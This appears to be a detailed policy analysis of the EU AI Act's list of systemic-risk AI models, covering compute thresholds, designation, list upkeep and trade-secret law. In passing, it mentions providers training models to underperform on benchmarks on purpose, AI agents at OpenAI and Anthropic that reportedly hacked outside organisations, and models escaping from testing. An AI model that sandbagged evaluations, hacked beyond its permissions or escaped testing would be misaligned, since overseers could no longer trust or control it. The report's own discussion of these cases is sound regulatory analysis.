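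The evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission "strongly" advises providers to add anything else that bears on the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, the numbers of parameters and training examples, and the techniques for processing data and training the model. Together these details come close to instructions for building the model, so a provider that wants to leave the category has to disclose far more of its secrets at this stage than one that accepts the classification and reports its compute.

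Timing is also a problem, because providers submit their arguments with the notification, which may come before training, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned model with existing models of similar design in such cases. Article 52 does not mention a later opportunity to submit arguments.

A provider may instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safety measures as grounds for this argument. This makes sense because the duty to maintain safeguards comes with the classification. If good safeguards took a model out of the category, its provider could then legally drop them. The provider can still use these measures to show that it meets its duty to mitigate risk. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed in showing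 that such a model presents no systemic risk, and it is hard to think of many.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and see its file, within the limits of confidentiality and business secrecy. The final decision must give reasons, but Article 52 sets no deadline for it.

Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. A company that stops its safety testing while it waits therefore takes a considerable risk.

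An acceptance can also be temporary. The provider has to notify again if it learns that the information behind the decision was seriously incomplete or wrong, or if the facts change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much more capable. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

### Designation by the Commission

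The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It then has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on the page Prighter's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
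- its capabilities in evaluations, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not assign weights to its criteria, and the preamble calls for an overall assessment. Only the criterion on market reach has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Digital Markets Act also uses 10,000 business users, but it counts active ones. Registered users are easier to accumulate, so a popular model could pass the threshold quickly. The Commission would still have to decide whether to designate it as a systemic-risk model.

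Lawyers could argue about whether reach is enough without advanced capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act allows the Commission to take reach into account. It cites the preamble, which mentions capabilities and reach separately, and the criteria in Annex XIII. Article 51 also refers to "capabilities or an impact", which suggests that impact can be enough. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a preamble cannot override an article. A designation would be easier for the Commission to defend if the widely used model were also fairly close to the frontier.

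The Commission can also designate a model when its provider fails to notify. It may fine the provider as well, and the provider's duties date from the moment the model met the condition.

The Commission first has to find the model. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, protecting whistleblowers and obtaining usage records from cloud companies. They note that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which makes many of those records hard for the EU to obtain. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission's new powers to request documents and examine models, but these powers help mainly once officials suspect something.

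Even then, only large discrepancies are good evidence. Hardware and parameter estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of two without dishonesty. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. A provider that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and claimed 9 × 10^24 would be hard to catch by comparing estimates.

### Reassessment and other ways out

The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it, but no earlier than six months after the designation. Under Article 52, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the original designation was wrong would have to go to the EU's courts instead.

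The provider must wait six months after designation before it can request a reassessment, but the Commission has no duty to review the model when that period ends. The Commission must take a request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess. For example, if it designates a model on 1 February 2027, the provider can make its request on 1 August at the earliest. If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation on 1 November, the provider cannot make another request until 1 May 2028.

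A model does not usually become less capable with age, so the most likely new reason for taking it off the list is that other models have overtaken it. A sharp fall in the number of users might also be a reason if the Commission had relied on the model's reach when listing it.

This right does not cover every model in the category:

| How the model entered the category | When the duties begin | Way out under Article 52 |
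|---|---|---|
| It exceeds the compute threshold and the provider notifies the Commission | When the model meets the condition | The Commission accepts arguments submitted with the notification |
| The Commission designates it under the Annex XIII criteria | When the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment, after at least six months |
| The Commission designates it because the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition | None specified |

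The top row means that a provider that properly notified a model in 2025 has no right to a reassessment in 2028, however outdated the model is by then. The provider could argue that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, since the law measures them against the most advanced models. But the presumption based on compute would still apply, and Article 52 has no procedure for rebutting it at that stage. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or finds an informal solution, models that qualify by compute will tend to stay in the category, and an accurate list would keep growing.

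### Is compute a good criterion?

On 14 October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to identify general-purpose and systemic-risk models. They include work by Erben and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues. The studies informed the Commission's guidelines but do not represent its position.

Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best available way to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Compute tends to rise with capabilities, providers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can partly verify it. But they worried about how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Their forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, and they recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Because that range is so wide, it would be unwise to rely on any single forecast of how long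 the list should be.

The main criticism is that compute is a poor guide to risk. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by the Canadian AI company Cohere, points to growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued the same year that the link between compute and capabilities was becoming less predictable, since small models often outperform larger ones. Better data and training methods can also improve a model without more compute.

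Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They report that once developers train a model for particular skills, compute only weakly predicts its average performance across many tasks, and that compute does not reliably predict performance on any one task. They reply that the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate the small ones. An earlier paper with the same main title, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), also defends compute as a way to find models that deserve further scrutiny. The two defences are not independent, since Heim is an author of both. Cohere has a commercial interest in the rules for model developers.

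The defence is convincing for early warning, because no benchmark can test a model that does not exist yet. It is weaker for reasoning models, which use extra compute after training to produce each answer. Erben and colleagues leave that compute out because they see it as a matter for whoever deploys the model, but the company that trained the model often sells the reasoning product too. The defence also works only if the Commission actually designates capable models that fall below the threshold.

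Another study in the series, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes condensing scores from a varied set of benchmarks into a simple measure of overall capability. This more direct measure would let regulators compare models on results. But scores can depend on how the tester words a question, and a provider can train a model to do badly on purpose. Benchmarks would be most useful for deciding disputes about finished models, where compute is weakest as a measure.

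### Measuring reach

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article written with its help. They worry about bias because a slight lean towards one side of a political question, which matters little in a single conversation, could shift public opinion over millions of them. They consider these harms less severe than the possible dangers of frontier models, but almost certainly already present.

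The study proposes that companies offering models to many users, through an app or an interface for software developers, report each model's monthly user numbers. The authorities would add up the figures across companies, which matters for open models because many firms may host the same one at once. A model's reach would become relevant only at something like millions of users, far above the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII. The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

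Outsiders would find it very hard to use public information to predict a designation based on reach. Download counts and search trends show that a model is popular, but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month. Surveys don't work either, because people know they use ChatGPT but often don't know which model is behind it. The user numbers that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act cover a whole service rather than a single model.

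Röttger and colleagues do not say whether the Commission should use this criterion. Using it would extend the list to weaker models and more providers, and officials would need expertise in social bias as well as in dangerous capabilities. Some of the resulting duties would also be poorly suited to the risk. For example, protecting a model's weights against theft does little about political bias if anyone can already use the model.

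### Decisions so far

By early December 2026, no designation under the AI Act and no accepted rebuttal was publicly known. In August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search service under a different law (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of how the Commission enforces the rules. Those inquiries are about agents that hacked outside organisations and do not show how the Commission classifies models.

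The lack of announced decisions is weak evidence that the Commission has made none. It has been able to designate models and rule on providers' arguments since 2 August 2025, and Article 52 does not require it to publish those decisions. A designation should eventually show up on the list, but an accepted rebuttal might never become visible, because the model would be absent from it, like one that had never come near the threshold.

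## Has the list been published, and what would keep it up to date?

The Commission does not appear to have published the list. By early December 2026, sixteen months after Article 52(6) began to apply, no list had turned up in the Commission's guidance on the AI Act or in press coverage of its enforcement. An April 2026 version of the Commission's FAQ tells companies that modify a model to use the original model's systemic-risk status when they work out their own duties, but it does not mention a list where they could look that status up.

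This evidence is not conclusive, because Article 52(6) does not say where the list must be published, and a notice in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, could have gone unreported. That seems unlikely, because law firms and reporters follow the AI Office closely and the first official list of systemic-risk models would be news.

On a generous reading of the law, the Commission must publish the list only once it has a confirmed model to put on it. By autumn 2026 that reading had become hard to defend. The FAQ gives notification as an example of a "straightforward" duty and says providers should notify "without any further delay", so the Commission has probably received some notifications. According to Cornelißen, the Commission also confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Only providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents. OpenAI could have reported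 voluntarily, but it more likely considers at least one of its models to be in that category.

### What the Commission has kept back

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU and so sees the requests its clients receive.

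The Office had to decide which recipients were systemic-risk providers before it could send them the additional questions. It must therefore have a working list, though the list may be provisional and may cover companies rather than models.

Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she did not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices"). The Commission asked how these companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

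The Commission separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these were developers that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission did not name these companies either. They do not necessarily have systemic-risk models, since a provider of quite a small model can also fail to publish the form. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) ("After a series of incidents, the EU demands information from dozens of companies") could give the impression that dozens of companies have such models.

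Even a leaked list of the companies that received requests would be a poor substitute for the official list. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received one, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. A list of recipients may therefore omit some of the most obvious candidates and include many companies whose models are far below the threshold.

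In September the Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's incident report, which is understandable while officials are looking into the case. Cornelißen, citing the German news site heise, reports that it also refused that month to say which model versions are available in the EU. This is odder, since companies advertise the versions they sell. Officials may have wanted to avoid confirming which versions were involved in the incidents, or they may not have been sure which releases count as separate models. Either way, the refusal does not suggest that a public list was about to appear.

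The Commission's plans for the year may explain part of the delay. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document from February that ranked the secondary rules still to be written. The priorities included procedural rules for general-purpose models and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. The Commission "de-prioritized" other rules, including the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model. It can still designate models under the criteria already in Annex XIII, but it probably does not plan to use them much, since it has put off refining them.

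The Commission had also promised providers "close informal cooperation" in the first year while they trained their models. Publishing names during these talks could have made companies more guarded. That argument has been weaker since August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Anyone who wants the names now can request access to the documents, but the Commission may refuse.

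### What outsiders can reconstruct

The nearest thing to an unofficial list comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. It has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It believes another 22 are below that level but cannot confidently rule them out.

These figures describe the market in about mid-2025, because the newest models in the table, such as Claude Opus 4, date from then. The 33 models do not include xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in a September 2026 summary as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The true number in December 2026 must be higher than 33, but there is no good public figure for by how much.

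To find candidates, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware for large training runs, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It then searched benchmarks and leaderboards, including some focused on China, for lesser-known models that scored as well as models known to be near or above the threshold. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing website.

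Estimating the compute is harder. If a company has disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or the hardware and the training time, the researchers can do the same calculation a provider would. If it hasn't, they use whatever clues they can find. For Mistral Large, they divided the known cost of training by a cloud company's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they used Anthropic's comments that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

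Where such clues are missing, Epoch AI can often estimate compute from a language model's test results. The method has four steps:

- collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known;
- for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score;
- use the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score;
- take the median of the results across all available benchmarks.

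The researchers tested the method by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low, but still put it above the threshold because the model's actual compute is so far over it.

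An error of this size matters for some models but not others. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that is 2.2 times too high, the actual figure is about 1.6 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. The same error would lower the figure for Claude 3 Opus from an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 to about 7 × 10^24, and the model would not meet the presumption.

The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which score higher because they use more computation for each answer. Epoch AI includes them because they are probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and OpenAI had the hardware to train at this scale. The video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 are in the table because they outperform a Meta model that was trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP.

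Only nine of the 33 entries are labelled "high-precision". Fourteen are "low-precision" and ten are "speculative", and eight of the speculative entries have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its wider database, gives 90% confidence ranges for a similar set of labels. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Its figure is 2.1 × 10^25, so the range would be about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. If that range is taken literally, even GPT-4 might not have crossed the threshold, although few people would think that likely.

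Six of the 33 estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. A provider using a method accurate to within 30%, as the Commission allows, could honestly report a figure below the threshold for any of them. One of the six, Inflection-2, has a disclosed figure of 1.0 × 10^25, and the Act's presumption requires more than 10^25.

The table also includes models worldwide, whereas the official list would cover only those on the EU market. One of its entries, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training at the time of the estimate. If the other models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, their providers have until August 2027 to comply. The best public count therefore consists almost entirely of models that the Commission may not yet have been formally notified about, and the models most likely to be on an official list today are newer than the table.

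Obscure models are another gap. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 156 met the institute's criteria for a notable model. Coverage is much better near the frontier. But as the frontier moves further above 10^25 FLOP, more of the models just over that level will be little known, and downstream companies most need an official answer about these models.

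### One model, several names

The European Commission counts everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, because providers change their models all the time and the Commission found no good boundary between a minor change and a new model. It is using the pre-training run "for now", which at least gives providers legal certainty.

Suppose a company in Munich finishes a pre-training run in January and sells the result as Isar 1. In April it trains the same model further, so that it can reason at length, and sells it as Isar 2. In September it starts again with a new pre-training run, but the improvement is modest, so it calls the result Isar 2.1. The Commission would count Isar 1 and Isar 2 as one model and Isar 2.1 as another, even though customers would assume that the big change came in April.

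If the list named only "Isar 1", a customer using Isar 2 would wrongly conclude that its model was not listed. Each entry therefore needs to include every name under which the provider sells the model, and the Commission has to add new names even when there is no new model in the legal sense. For a provider that releases a version every few weeks and does one large pre-training run a year, most updates to the list would only add a name.

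Outsiders can sometimes work out which releases belong together. DeepSeek disclosed that it had built its reasoning model R1 on its earlier model V3, and Epoch AI counts the two as one. OpenAI's models are harder to group. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have separate rows in the table of 33, but the Commission would count GPT-4o and o1 as a single model if they came from the same pre-training run. The table may therefore have more entries than an official list of the same models would.

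Providers know which of their releases come from which training run, and the Commission can make them report this. It could also require an update with every launch. According to Cornelißen, the Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, so these replies would be more reliable than anything an outsider could infer from product names.

The rule covers only versions made by the same provider or on its behalf. If another company retrains Isar 1 heavily enough to become a provider itself, its version is a separate model and may need its own entry. The Commission also says its approach may change as the technology does. If it later adopted a narrower definition, it might have to split some entries, even though the models had not changed.

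### When entries should change

Article 52(6) requires an up-to-date list but does not specify which events should trigger an update. Most of them follow from the rest of the Act:

| Event | Change to the list | How the Commission would know |
|---|---|---|
| A notified model reaches the EU market | New entry | The launch announcement, or its own inquiries |
| A provider releases another version from the same pre-training run | New name in an existing entry | The launch announcement, or its own inquiries |
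| The Commission designates a model | New entry | Its own decision |
| The Commission accepts a provider's arguments or ends a designation | Entry closed | Its own decision |
| A provider stops selling a model | Note with the date | The provider's announcement |
| The Commission changes the compute threshold | Review of the entries based on compute | Its own decision |
| The extra time for older models ends on 2 August 2027 | Possibly many new entries at once | Notifications from providers |

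The Commission controls only some of these events. It can update the list on the day it designates a model, but it may learn of a new release at the same time as everyone else.

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model before release, it makes sense to list the model only once it reaches the EU market. Listing it on notification would reveal a product that the company might never sell. But Article 52 does not require a second notice at launch, so officials would need to check their file of pending models against new releases. Because a company can rename a model before launch, the file should identify the pre-training run as well as the planned name.

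A company might also launch a model gradually, first using it internally, then offering it to a few customers and finally selling it to everyone. The Commission already treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, so the legal date may come well before the public launch. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Euronews reported in October that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had raised this question. If the Act does not cover them, a model that hacked outside organisations could still be left off the list because it was experimental.

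The Act does not specify what happens to an entry when a provider stops selling a model. It would be better to keep the entry and add the date sales ended, much as the Commission's web page on platforms still shows Stripchat. Deleting the entry would be simpler, but the model may still be running inside customers' products, and people who downloaded its weights can keep using them. Anyone who has modified the model also needs to know its status.

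Availability can also change suddenly. Cornelißen advises companies to plan for losing access to a model version, citing the US blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to show how fast this can happen. A model that is off the market for a few weeks is still as capable as before, so its systemic-risk status should not depend on whether it is on sale on a given day.

The largest single update could come in August 2027, when the extra time for older models ends, since most of the 33 models in the table could be affected. Some of them will be obsolete by then. The Commission could spread out the work by asking the providers of older models for information earlier, and it would also learn which of those models are still in use.

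### A moving standard and a fixed number

The European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Taken literally, this means that an unchanged model can leave the category when better ones appear. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a model that matched the largest training run on its release would have a fifth of the frontier's compute a year later and a twenty-fifth after two years. A list that followed the definition strictly would be short, and few models would stay on it for long.

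The compute threshold stays fixed unless the Commission changes it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold and training Grok 4 took about fifty times as much as the threshold. The presumption therefore covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, and a provider that has already notified its model has no formal way to have its classification reconsidered.

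The European Commission says it may consider information that a provider submits after its notification, and that a decision on the provider's arguments against classification may set conditions for a future reassessment. For example, it could reject the arguments while the model is still in training but agree to look again once benchmark results are available. Such conditions would give officials a date on which to check the entry. But the Commission can choose whether to set them, and a provider that never contested its classification would have no such decision to rely on.

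Changing the threshold would update many entries at once. Article 51, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, says the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission would make the change by delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block.

These developments support different changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let a company reach a given capability level with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, there is reason to raise it, because cheaper and faster hardware lets more companies exceed 10^25 FLOP. The legal definition compares a model with the most advanced models of its time, so the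 case for raising the threshold seems stronger. The Commission could still designate the smaller models that worry it.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Of the 25 models in the table with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended, and the figure for Opus 4 is speculative.

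Raising the threshold could, oddly, impose provider duties on some companies that modify a model without knowing its original training compute. The company in Lyon, for example, used 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model. Its fixed limit is a third of the current threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24, so it has no duties as a provider. If the threshold rose to 10^26 and the original model left the category, the limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 and the company would be over it. If the original stayed in the category, the limit would rise to about 3.3 × 10^25. The Commission would have to clarify whether the new limits applied to existing modifications, and the list would have to show when each model left.

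Another option would be to set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. That would keep the list short. Epoch AI finds that about three notable models have exceeded that level in a typical year, and extrapolates the trend to about 11 in 2030. But one company's huge training run could immediately remove its competitors' models from the category, even though those models would be no less dangerous. The compute used in the largest run might also be secret, in which case providers could not calculate the threshold.

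### How long the list could get

The published forecasts agree that the number of qualifying models will grow but disagree about how fast. Erben and colleagues reported a range of 25 to 2,007 models. By mid-2025 the count was 33, which is above the bottom of that range but does little to narrow the rest. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. That would be a large increase on 33 but would leave the total far below 2,007.

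The most detailed of these forecasts counts models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, so it gives a lower bound on how many models would exceed the current threshold. Epoch AI first projected the largest training run of each year from trends in investment, hardware prices and training time. It then projected how many notable models companies would release, assumed that their training compute would be distributed below the largest run roughly as it had been in the past, and counted how many would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

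| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after the clusters under construction are finished | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investors expect AI to automate much of the economy | About 80 | 528 |

The median forecast also predicted about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. The table of 33 entries shows two in mid-2025, and Grok 4 brings the total to three. Eight entries have no estimate, so the real number could already have been several higher. This is compatible with the median forecast and does not rule out the conservative one. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, probably because companies disclose so little rather than because growth stopped.

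Epoch AI concludes that regulators who rely on a compute threshold will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. The forecast counts new training runs rather than releases. This is close to how the Commission defines a model, so the forecast also gives a rough idea of how much work it would take to keep a list current.

In the median scenario, about 20 models cross 10^26 FLOP during 2026, and an average of nearly 70 a year do so between 2027 and 2030. If the Commission updated its list once a year, as the Financial Stability Board does for banks, the list would be missing about ten models on average in 2026 and about 34 in the later period. If the Commission instead added each model within two weeks of its launch, the same time providers have to submit their notifications, the list would rarely be missing more than one or two models in 2026, and typically two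 or three by the end of the decade. All of these numbers would be higher at the actual threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

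## What information about an AI model does the law protect from disclosure?

The secrecy clause in Article 52(6) limits what the Commission may put in each list entry. It covers intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets. These categories overlap but differ in what they protect. Copyright stops people from copying a work but does little to keep facts about it secret. Trade secret law protects secrecy, but only while the information is actually secret. Confidential business information is the vaguest category and restricts Commission officials most directly.

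### Trade secrets

Article 2(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually known as the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions. Information is a trade secret only if it meets all of them:

- people who normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

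Information can be secret "as a body" even if its parts are not, so a company can have a trade secret in a combination of public material, such as the exact mix of web pages, books and code it used to train a model. The value condition is easy to meet, because potential value counts and it is enough that disclosure would probably harm the company's ability to compete. The third condition requires the company to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A provider that let any employee copy its training recipe to a private laptop, without a confidentiality agreement, might lose protection even if nobody ever leaked the recipe.

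A trade secret gives its holder no monopoly on the information. Another company may discover the same information independently, or work it out by studying and testing a product on the market, unless a contract forbids this. For example, a competitor may send a chatbot thousands of questions to learn how it behaves, though the provider's terms of use might prohibit this.

The Directive mainly gives companies remedies against competitors, former employees and thieves. Under Article 1(2), it does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or the authorities in the public interest, or laws that require or allow EU institutions to disclose information businesses have submitted to them. Disclosing a trade secret is also lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it (Article 3(2)).

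Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets "in accordance with Union and national law". But the main EU law on trade secrets, the Trade Secrets Directive, leaves the rules on disclosure by EU institutions untouched, and Article 52(6) is one of those rules, so each law leaves the matter to the other. The Directive's preamble resolves this by stating that public authorities keep whatever duties of confidentiality they already have. For the Commission, those duties come from the EU Treaties and Article 78 of the AI Act.

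The Directive also has an exception for people who reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct, as long as they act to protect the general public interest. An employee who disclosed that a company had trained a model far above the compute threshold without notifying the Commission could probably rely on this exception.

### Copyright and database rights

Copyright clearly covers source code, the human-readable instructions that engineers write. The EU's Software Directive of 2009 protects computer programs, but not the ideas behind them. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (C-406/10), the Court of Justice held in 2012 that copyright in a program does not extend to its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. A rival may therefore write new code that does the same job as a provider's training code, as long as it does not copy the original.

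Scholars disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights. EU copyright law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, the result of free and creative choices. Sceptics argue that nobody chooses the billions of numbers in a model, because an optimisation program finds them. Others argue that engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training settings, and that the weights are part of a computer program because they determine what the software does.

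The sceptics seem to have the better case. The engineers do make choices, but these are largely technical and determine how the search for the numbers runs rather than what the numbers will be. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question.

Copyright holders whose work was used to train a model may also have rights in its weights. In November 2025, a Munich court held that a model which had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA against OpenAI. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training images because it did not store them.

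The EU's 1996 Database Directive can protect a dataset in two ways. Copyright applies if the selection or arrangement of the contents is creative. A separate database right protects a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (C-203/02), the Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count towards this investment. A cleaned-up collection of existing web pages therefore qualifies more easily than a set of examples that the company generated itself.

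The database right is also limited to makers established in the EU, so Mistral could claim it for a dataset it built in Paris, but an American company could not claim it for one it built in California. Even for EU makers, the right fits model weights badly, because a database must consist of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing by itself.

Intellectual property matters less for the list than the wording of Article 52(6) suggests, because stating a fact about a model doesn't copy its code or weights. It would become a real obstacle if the Commission published a provider's documents, or if it described an invention before the provider had applied for a patent, since an invention that is already public generally can't get a European patent.

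### Confidential business information

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU imposes a duty of professional secrecy on EU officials. The earlier article that imposed the same duty, quoted in the Court of First Instance's *Pergan Hilfsstoffe für industrielle Prozesse GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), forbade them to disclose information "of the kind covered by the obligation of professional secrecy". The Treaty does not define that kind of information precisely, so the courts had to define it.

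The usual test comes from the Court of First Instance's *Bank Austria Creditanstalt AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2006). (This court, now called the General Court, ranks below the Court of Justice.) In 2002 the Commission had fined eight Austrian banks for a cartel. It wanted to publish its decision, and Bank Austria went to court to keep parts of it out of the public version. The bank lost. The judges held that professional secrecy covers information if:

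- only a limited number of people know it;
- disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to someone else;
- the interests that disclosure would harm are objectively worthy of protection.

The last condition is not part of the definition of a trade secret. Bank Austria's interest in keeping the details of its cartel secret did not deserve protection, however much publication might harm the bank. By the same reasoning, a provider could hardly use professional secrecy to hide its failure to notify the Commission of a model.

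The duty can even cover a company's name. The Commission had dropped its case against Pergan over a chemicals cartel because too much time had passed, but its published decision still described Pergan's part in the cartel. Pergan could not challenge findings in a decision not addressed to it, and the court ruled in its favour. A provider would struggle to use this argument against the list, because an entry does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

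Confidential business information is a broader category than trade secrets in that the Bank Austria test does not depend on what steps the company took to guard the information, but narrower in that the harm from disclosure must be serious. The Court of Justice held in *Evonik Degussa* (2017) and *Baumeister* (2018) that business information at least five years old is normally no longer confidential, unless the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. Five years is a long time in AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the details of its training will not reach that age until about 2028, when few people may still be interested in them.

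It is not settled whether a company must always pass this test. In litigation with Amazon, the Commission argued that Amazon had to show serious harm and an interest worthy of protection before it could invoke its rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In a 2024 order (available on BAILII), the Vice-President of the Court of Justice replied that neither the Charter's wording nor the case law obviously required this, and left the point to the judges in the main case.

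### Weights, training data and source code

The table applies these rules to the three most valuable parts of a model.

| | Trade secret | Copyright | Database right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that the provider keeps on its own servers | Almost certainly | Disputed | Unlikely |
| Weights that anyone can download | No | Disputed | Unlikely |
| The provider's own unpublished source code | Usually | Yes | No |
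| A private training dataset | The selection and mix, and any unpublished material | In the individual works, and in a creative selection | Possible for EU makers |

Model weights kept on a provider's own servers are among the clearest examples of a trade secret. Outsiders do not have them, training may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief could run the model without paying for the training. The only condition open to serious dispute is whether the provider's security was reasonable. The weights would also easily pass the Bank Austria test.

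Training data is harder to protect because most of it comes from sources that are not secret, such as Wikipedia. A provider can still claim confidentiality for its filtering rules, the proportions in which it mixed its sources, and material it bought or commissioned. The price it paid a newspaper for its archive is probably confidential too, and the newspaper has its own interest in keeping that price from its other customers.

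Source code usually has both copyright and trade secret protection, but companies build much of their training software on open-source components. Only the code that a provider has added and kept private can be its trade secret. Even within that code, the secret may be a few lines that make training more stable or cheaper, while any competent team could write the rest.

### What open release does to secrecy

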